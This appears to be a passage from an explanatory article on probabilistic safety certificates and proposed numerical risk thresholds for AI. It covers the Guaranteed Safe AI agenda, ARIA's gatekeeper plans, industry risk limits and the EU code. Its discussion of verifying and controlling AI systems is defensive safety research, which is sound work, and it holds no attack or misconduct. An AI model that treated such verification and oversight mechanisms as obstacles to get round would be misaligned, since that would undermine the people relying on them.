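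The failure in such a case can be purely numerical. The walker who corrects half of her deviation at every step falls into the ditch about once in 2 × 10¹⁷ steps, so her escape probability over the year is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. The function V_H, the probability of escaping within H steps, is a certificate with a slack of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, and it gives a bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. That bound is only about twice the true value and far below one in a thousand, but a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ cannot verify the certificate.

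Piecewise-constant certificates are easier to check, because the program can recompute η and β directly from the final constants. Double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, which can resolve a slack of 3 × 10⁻¹² on a grid of a few thousand cells if the transition probabilities are accurate enough.

Certifying one hour at a time does not allow more slack per step. A year has 8,766 hours, so each hour's escape probability can be at most about 10⁻⁷. An hour has 36,000 steps, so the slack per step is again limited to 3 × 10⁻¹². The initial value now counts 8,766 times instead of once, and the system must also be back in its initial set at the start of every hour.

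### Splitting a limit among parts

Adding up the hourly probabilities relies on the union bound, or Boole's inequality, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Engineers also use it to divide a limit among the parts of a machine. If a limit of 5 per cent is divided equally among ten parts, each part may have an escape probability of up to 0.5 per cent.

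*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) works out how much the union bound itself overestimates the probability of failure. The sum of the individual probabilities is exact if no two failures can happen together, but it is N times the true probability if all N failures always happen together. For independent failures the overestimate is small. If many parts have failure probabilities that add up to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.995 per cent.

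*Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) proves that when events are known only to be pairwise independent, the union bound is at most 4/3 of the tightest possible bound. Two fair coins reach this limit, because the probabilities of heads add up to 1 and the chance of at least one head is 3/4.

The larger loss comes from the certificates, because each part adds the excess in its certified bound to the total, even if it contributes no risk. For example, a machine might have 51 independent parts, each like the two-variable system that halves at every step, with a certified bound of 0.001 and an escape probability of about 0.0002. The total bound is then 0.051, which exceeds a 5 per cent limit although the true risk is about 1 per cent. If one part is the Dubins car, with a certified bound of 0.13 and an escape probability of zero, the total bound exceeds the limit however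 safe the other parts are.

Splitting a limit also gives each part a smaller probability to meet, and a bound with constant slack is loosest at small probabilities. If ten walkers on separate footpaths share a limit of 5 per cent equally, each needs a bound of 0.005. The quadratic that ignores small deviations gives that bound only if σ is at most 1.7 centimetres, and at 1.7 centimetres each walker's escape probability is about 10⁻⁴⁵. An exact calculation would allow σ up to about 9 centimetres.

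Unequal shares can recover some of the loss. *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020) notes that an equal split is usually much too cautious, especially when only a few constraints are ever violated or when some are perfectly correlated. The 2014 planning paper illustrates an unequal split with a racing driver who keeps close to the wall at the corner, where it saves time, and well away from it on the straight. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) builds this kind of split into a controller. For certified parts, adding all the bounds and comparing the total with the limit lets a part with a loose bound use what the others leave over, as long as the total stays within the limit.

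### Looseness and a wrong model

The looseness ratio compares two numbers from the same model, so it does not measure how far the model is from the real system. A bound that is 14 times too high for the model can therefore still be below the real escape probability. If the real footpath slopes slightly, so that each step drifts 5 centimetres towards the nearer ditch, the walker is beyond the edge at step ten with probability 0.21. Her escape probability is then at least 0.21, which is above the certified 0.1614.

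Part of the looseness protects against specific errors. The certificate x² assumes only that the noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of at most 10 centimetres. Its bound of 0.1625 therefore holds for any noise distribution with these properties, including a coin toss between 10 centimetres left and 10 centimetres right. It does not hold for noise with a drift. To cover a drift of up to 1 millimetre per step, the slack has to rise from 0.010 to 0.012 and the bound to about 0.18. To cover 5 centimetres per step, the bound would have to rise to about 1.19. Allowances for model error should be included in the certificate's conditions, where their effect on the bound is visible.

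It is easy to use the same margin between a loose bound and the true escape probability to excuse several modelling errors. Suppose the real walker starts 35 centimetres off centre instead of 25, takes steps of 12 centimetres instead of 10 and drifts 3 centimetres per step towards the nearer ditch. Separately, these errors raise her escape probability to roughly 3, 3 and 8 per cent, so each seems to fit under a bound of 16 per cent. Together they raise it to at least 17 per cent. Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for the UK nuclear industry, warns against citing one cautious assumption in answer to a series of new problems until no margin remains.

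Model errors matter most when the certified probability is very small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the probability of a catastrophe X if the argument A behind the calculation is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In one example, a report gives the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million.

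The same formula applies to a neural certificate that proves a failure probability of at most one in a million. Suppose its model has a one in a thousand chance of being badly wrong, and that the system fails one time in ten if it is. The estimated failure probability is then at most about one in 10,000, almost all of it from the chance that the model is wrong. Making the certificate a thousand times tighter would reduce this by only 1 per cent. For the walker at a 5 per cent threshold, the same model risk would add only 0.01 percentage points, so the looseness of the bound matters much more.

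Ord and colleagues separate errors of theory, model and calculation, and suggest that a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations is not unreasonable. Adding an independent argument reduces the chance that all the arguments are flawed. An interval chain or a simulation can expose a false certificate from an inaccurate solver, but it is not independent evidence about the noise if it uses the same equations. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) adds model errors to the estimated risk as separate terms, alongside sampling error.

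### Conservative and best-estimate figures

Nuclear engineers have long used both conservative risk figures, which err on the safe side, and best estimates, which aim at the likely value. Under the UK guide, they use conservative figures to check that a plant can cope with the accidents it was designed for, but normally use best estimates for the overall probability of harm. If three inputs are each ten times too high, the calculated dose is 1,000 times too high because the errors multiply.

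The guide also gives examples of harm from excessive caution. In one, designers gave a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid they could expect. The tank ran too cold, so the operators shut down two of the coils. A later review found that a disused coil could leak, fill with radioactive liquid and carry it outside the shielding when someone restarted it. Designers may likewise add equipment with its own hazards to a safe design that fails a test because the bound is loose.

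To keep a dose calculation reasonably cautious, the nuclear guide recommends high values for about two inputs and averages for the rest. This remedy does not work for certificates, because a certificate's proof requires every condition to hold at every state it covers. Replacing the largest expected rise with an average one would produce an estimate with no guarantee.

The guide's other advice does apply here. It recommends running a best-estimate analysis beside the conservative one and openly identifying cautious assumptions. It also warns that mixing the two kinds of figure in one total can distort where the highest risks appear to lie, as the Dubins car does to the machine's total. Even a best estimate needs scrutiny. At one company, the worst-case doses were about 200 times the best estimates, and a review found that even the best estimates were conservative. Modarres, Krahn and O'Brien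 (2021) propose a probabilistic way to reduce conservatism while keeping safety margins, and apply it to two non-reactor nuclear facilities.

The guide suggests looking for unnecessary caution in the calculation when a dose is just above a limit, and advises against rounding up a dose just below it to be safe. The equivalent for a certificate is to keep the threshold and look for a tighter proof. The exponential certificate gives a bound of 0.0615 on the walker's escape probability, which is close enough to 5 per cent that a fine interval chain is worth trying.

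A useful report of a certificate therefore gives four things together:

- the certified bound, with a note on whether anyone checked the conditions exactly or only to a solver's tolerance
- a proven lower limit or a simulated interval for the escape probability
- the horizon, in steps and in real time
- the initial set

For the walker, the entry would list a certified bound of 0.1614, a lower limit of 0.0089, ten steps, and a start within 25 centimetres of the centre line. If simulation were used instead of the lower limit, 10,000 runs from the worst start would give an interval of about 0.0095 to 0.0137. Since the whole interval is below the 5 per cent threshold, a tighter method has a good chance of passing her. If the whole interval were above the threshold, probably no valid method could pass her.

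When a bound is stated without its horizon and initial set, someone can choose them so that it passes almost any threshold. For example, the function x² gives the walker a bound of 0.04 + 0.01, or 5 per cent, for a single step and a start within 20 centimetres of the centre line.

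## Probability thresholds proposed for AI

A certified bound can be used to pass or fail a system only if someone has set a threshold. Aviation and nuclear regulators have numerical limits on the probability of disaster, and people who want similar guarantees for AI often cite these limits. A research agenda, the plan of a British government funding programme, a policy paper and an EU code of practice all describe what a limit on AI risk should cover, but none gives a number.

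### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a research agenda for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. In the footpath example, the world model is the equation for the walker's steps, the specification requires that she stay out of the ditch for ten steps with some minimum probability, and the verifier checks the certificate's four conditions.

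Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1. Level 9 requires a sound bound, one no lower than the true probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. A valid supermartingale certificate therefore reaches level 9, and x² for the walker reaches level 10. The scale does not measure how loose a bound is, so the constant function 1, which gives only the trivial bound of 1, also reaches level 9.

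In the formal definition, a system qualifies if the verified value lies in "some permissible set". Dalrymple and colleagues leave the choice of that set to society, ideally through collective deliberation. They suggest counting harmful events of a given size per year, and want standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices.

Their only worked figure is for testing, which they consider too weak a basis for such guarantees. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This overstates the evidence, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without failure. At 95 per cent confidence, the test shows only that the rate is at most three failures per million miles.

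The world model can return a set of possible distributions, as an interval Markov chain does, instead of a single probability for each outcome. The verifier then has to account for the worst distribution in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour, which nobody can model both accurately and transparently.

Worst-case modelling adds looseness that the looseness ratio does not measure. Suppose a passer-by may push the walker 5 centimetres towards the nearer ditch at any step, and the model allows every pattern of pushing. The bound must then cover a push at every step, which is the same as the steady drift in the earlier example and gives an escape probability of at least 0.21. Real passers-by may hardly ever push anyone, but no certificate for this model can prove a bound below 0.21.

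Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for an unreliable world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that acts ten times a second for a year, limiting the loss of probability to one in a thousand requires ε to be about 3 × 10⁻¹², which is also the largest slack per step that a certificate could have under that limit. Showing by observation alone that a model is this reliable would take about 3,000 years of operation without an error.

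### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, set out to put this agenda into practice in early 2024, with Dalrymple as programme director. It originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. ARIA promised quantitative guarantees of the kind people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

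The programme has since shifted its focus to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in late 2027. In an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so paying a team to train specialised ones no longer seemed worthwhile. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann (2026) writes that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before.

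Ammann lists reach-avoid supermartingales among the kinds of evidence that the new tools should handle, and ARIA funds the project "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic", led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham. But the thesis reports no certified escape probability for any system and sets no limit on one. Its main evidence that verified systems can withstand attack in practice is an older programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency. In that programme, formally verified software, including software on a manned helicopter, held up under sustained attack by expert testers.

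As of November 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A proof about such software covers every case, so there is no probability to bound. How loose a bound may be will become a question when the programme moves on to machines in uncertain surroundings, such as energy grids and industrial plants.

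As an example of a probabilistic specification, Ammann gives an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. An ordinary certificate is not enough to prove such a claim, because limiting the increase in a probability requires an upper bound on the new value and a lower bound on the old one. Suppose the gardener already has the flat footpath and considers replacing it with the sloping one, where the walker ends in the ditch with probability 0.079. The certified upper bound for the flat path is 0.161, and subtracting it from 0.079 suggests that the change reduces the risk by 0.082, when in fact it raises the risk by 0.067. Subtracting the proven lower bound of 0.0089 instead gives a valid result, an increase of at most 0.070.

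### Limits from aviation and nuclear power

The policy paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contains the fullest set of comparison figures, which are limits from other industries.

| Industry | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failures that would prevent safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
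| Many regulators | Death of an individual | 1 in a million per year |
| Various countries and industries | Accidents that kill 1,000 people | from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year |
| US rocket launches | The three main hazards of a launch together | 1 in 10,000 |

According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Copying would not settle a number for AI, because existing limits differ. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a risk of one in a million per year is acceptable under one British limit for transporting dangerous substances, while a risk of one in a billion per year is too high under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels.

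Published certificates fall far short of the aviation limit of one in a billion per hour. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, so that limit allows a slack of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step. The solver used for many polynomial certificates has a default tolerance over 300,000 times larger.

The neural certificates of Badings and colleagues avoid the slack and prove failure probabilities of at most one in a million, with no time limit, for systems with two or three state variables. But each certificate covers a single run that ends at a target. For a machine that made one such run every minute, the bounds would add up to 0.00006 per hour, 60,000 times the aviation limit.

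Smaller certified bounds exist, but for simpler problems. The exponential certificate for Brownian motion gives a bound slightly below one in a billion for one variable over one second. For quadrotors over ten steps, the bound with six state variables is about one in 100,000, ignoring solver error, and the bound with eight is 0.44.

Many industries use two risk limits, as British nuclear power does. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. In many such schemes, operators must reduce a risk between the limits until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Loose bounds cause fewer problems under this arrangement than under a single threshold. If the limits are one in 10,000 and one in a million, a plant whose true risk is at the lower limit can have a bound up to 100 times too high without failing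 outright, though its operator may have to pay for unnecessary precautions.

A maximum ratio of 100 between the bound and the true probability would allow the exponential certificate for Brownian motion, which is 9.3 times too high at a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. But it would rule out every certificate with a constant slack for the same event, because those bounds are more than 100 million times too high.

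Nuclear risk limits may be meant for comparison with best estimates, which British nuclear engineers normally use for the overall probability of harm. If AI regulators borrowed such a limit and compared certified upper bounds with it, they would hold AI systems to a stricter test than nuclear plants. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals mostly to judge which general requirements all plants should meet.

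### Deciding or informing

Koessler and colleagues compare two kinds of threshold for AI. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give useful instructions for making a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safety measures. They consider risk thresholds better in principle, because these address harm directly and allow one standard for different dangers. In practice they recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable.

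Risk thresholds would then mostly help set the capability thresholds. A developer would first choose an acceptable probability of harm, then trace the ways a model could cause that harm, and finally identify the capability level at which the probability would exceed the limit. Koessler and colleagues want the numbers to inform these choices without determining them. If a model exceeded a risk threshold, the developer might notify its board or the regulator, or test the model further.

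They give no limit of their own. Their figure of a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon only illustrates the kind of risk that a company might implicitly accept when it releases a model. They do set out what a number would have to specify:

- The period. Twelve months would match the business year, but developing a biological weapon can take longer.
- The place. Harm could occur anywhere in the world, since companies sell their services globally.
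- The comparison. Where AI adds to an existing danger, the limit should apply to the increase, in absolute terms.
- The causes. The limit could cover only direct harm from an AI system and leave out effects such as job losses.

A certificate's horizon and unsafe set would have to match all of these choices. The comparison is the hardest to match, as the gardener's two paths show. Developers know what their models can do, but they also lack some of the relevant information, because governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse those models.

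Koessler and colleagues say that whoever sets a limit must also decide how many safe systems to reject for each dangerous one that passes. If a system passes only when a sound upper bound on its escape probability is below the threshold, then no system that is dangerous under the model passes, however many safe ones are rejected. This is one extreme of the tradeoff, and a regulator might adopt it without discussing the choice.

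### Capability tiers in the EU code and company policies

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers of the most powerful general AI models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of Dalrymple's, as a working-group chair and Markus Anderljung, a co-author of Koessler's, as a vice-chair. The chapter contains elements of both approaches. Its example safety measures include techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", but decisions to release a model rest mainly on capability.

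Developers who sign the code must define measurable risk tiers for each serious risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The tiers must be based on capabilities and may also include risk estimates. Capability tiers are compulsory for a short list of specified risks, so a developer with a certified bound on the probability of one of these harms could use it only to supplement the tiers. For other risks, developers may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, and these could include a probability limit.

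Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate can be as simple as "moderate" or "critical". The code's example of a numerical estimate uses letters in place of percentages and sums of money. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and they must send the EU's AI Office a written justification, including the conditions under which it would no longer hold. This justification resembles a safety case, the structured argument that nuclear and other regulators require. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases to check companies' risk estimates.

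According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the code lets developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable but requires them to do so in advance.

Company policies took the same approach. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and they could define these by capabilities or by estimates of risk. Koessler and colleagues found at about that time that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies with capability thresholds. OpenAI's policy called them risk thresholds. The companies seemed mostly to ask whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, without asking how likely the harm was, although at least one planned to consider likelihood later. Koessler and colleagues warn that leaving out likelihood can make thresholds too strict, for example when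 the people who would misuse a model have no access to it. Worst-case world models can have the same fault. (Companies have revised these policies since.)

Capability tests tend to err in the opposite direction from certificates. A test sets only a lower limit on what a model can do, because a better attempt to bring out its abilities might reveal more. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* therefore requires a safety margin to allow for weak testing, improvements after the test, and safety measures that fail or are bypassed, but it does not say how large the margin should be. A certified bound already includes a margin for imprecise calculation, but it would need a separate allowance for changes to the system after the proof.

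### The dispute over quantitative guarantees

One of critics' two main objections to quantitative guarantees for AI is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is unreliable. Second, the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans. If a system can predict the world well enough to do that, they reason, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

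The first answer is sound, but at low thresholds the allowance for uncertainty can dominate the result, as in the earlier example based on Ord and colleagues. The second answer supports less than it seems to. An AI system may predict the world well through a neural network that nobody can inspect, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that models of human behaviour may have to choose between accuracy and transparency. The argument also does not apply to accidents or to people who misuse a less capable system. The last answer gives a convincing reason to state assumptions, but it does not make the resulting number accurate.

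The other objection is that nobody can estimate the probabilities. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to learn from, the worst events are rare, some dangers are unknown, and researchers do not understand well why AI systems fail. They add that a numerical limit rewards companies for producing low estimates, and that the uncertainty lets companies reach the result they want "with an added veneer of plausibility". A certificate removes some of this freedom, because anyone can recheck its conditions. But companies can still choose the world model, unsafe set and horizon, and these choices can change the answer just as much. Dalrymple and colleagues expect regulators and the public to challenge such choices once they are explicit.

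People who accept quantitative guarantees can still disagree about loose ones. The argument for loose guarantees is that they err on the safe side. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models that overstate what could happen, where feasible, and they discuss specifications that are sufficient but not necessary for safety. A developer who relies on a sound bound may reject a safe system but will not release a dangerous one as long as the model holds. For harm on the scale these proposals address, releasing a dangerous system is far worse than rejecting a safe one.

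The argument against loose bounds is that if they keep every useful system from passing, developers have a strong reason to ignore the test or ask for a higher threshold. A higher threshold would also pass systems with tight bounds and real risks. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that developers have an incentive to disregard a costly safety measure. They reply that some of the cost of guarantees is a one-off, since the specifications and verification methods can serve many systems. That does not address looseness, because cheaper verification would still produce the same loose bound.

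The calculations on small systems suggest that what a regulator can do about a loose bound depends on why it is loose. If the cause is a constant slack, the regulator can keep the threshold and ask for a better certificate, such as the exponential function for Brownian motion. No certificate will help if the cause is a worst-case model of human behaviour, and someone then has to justify a narrower model. For general-purpose AI models the question is still hypothetical, because Ammann's thesis gives no certified probability of harm for them and the certificates compared here cover systems with at most eight state variables.

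The EU code lets developers change their risk tiers, and so relax a threshold, when they update their safety framework. But they must record how and why they made the change and give the AI Office the new version within five business days.
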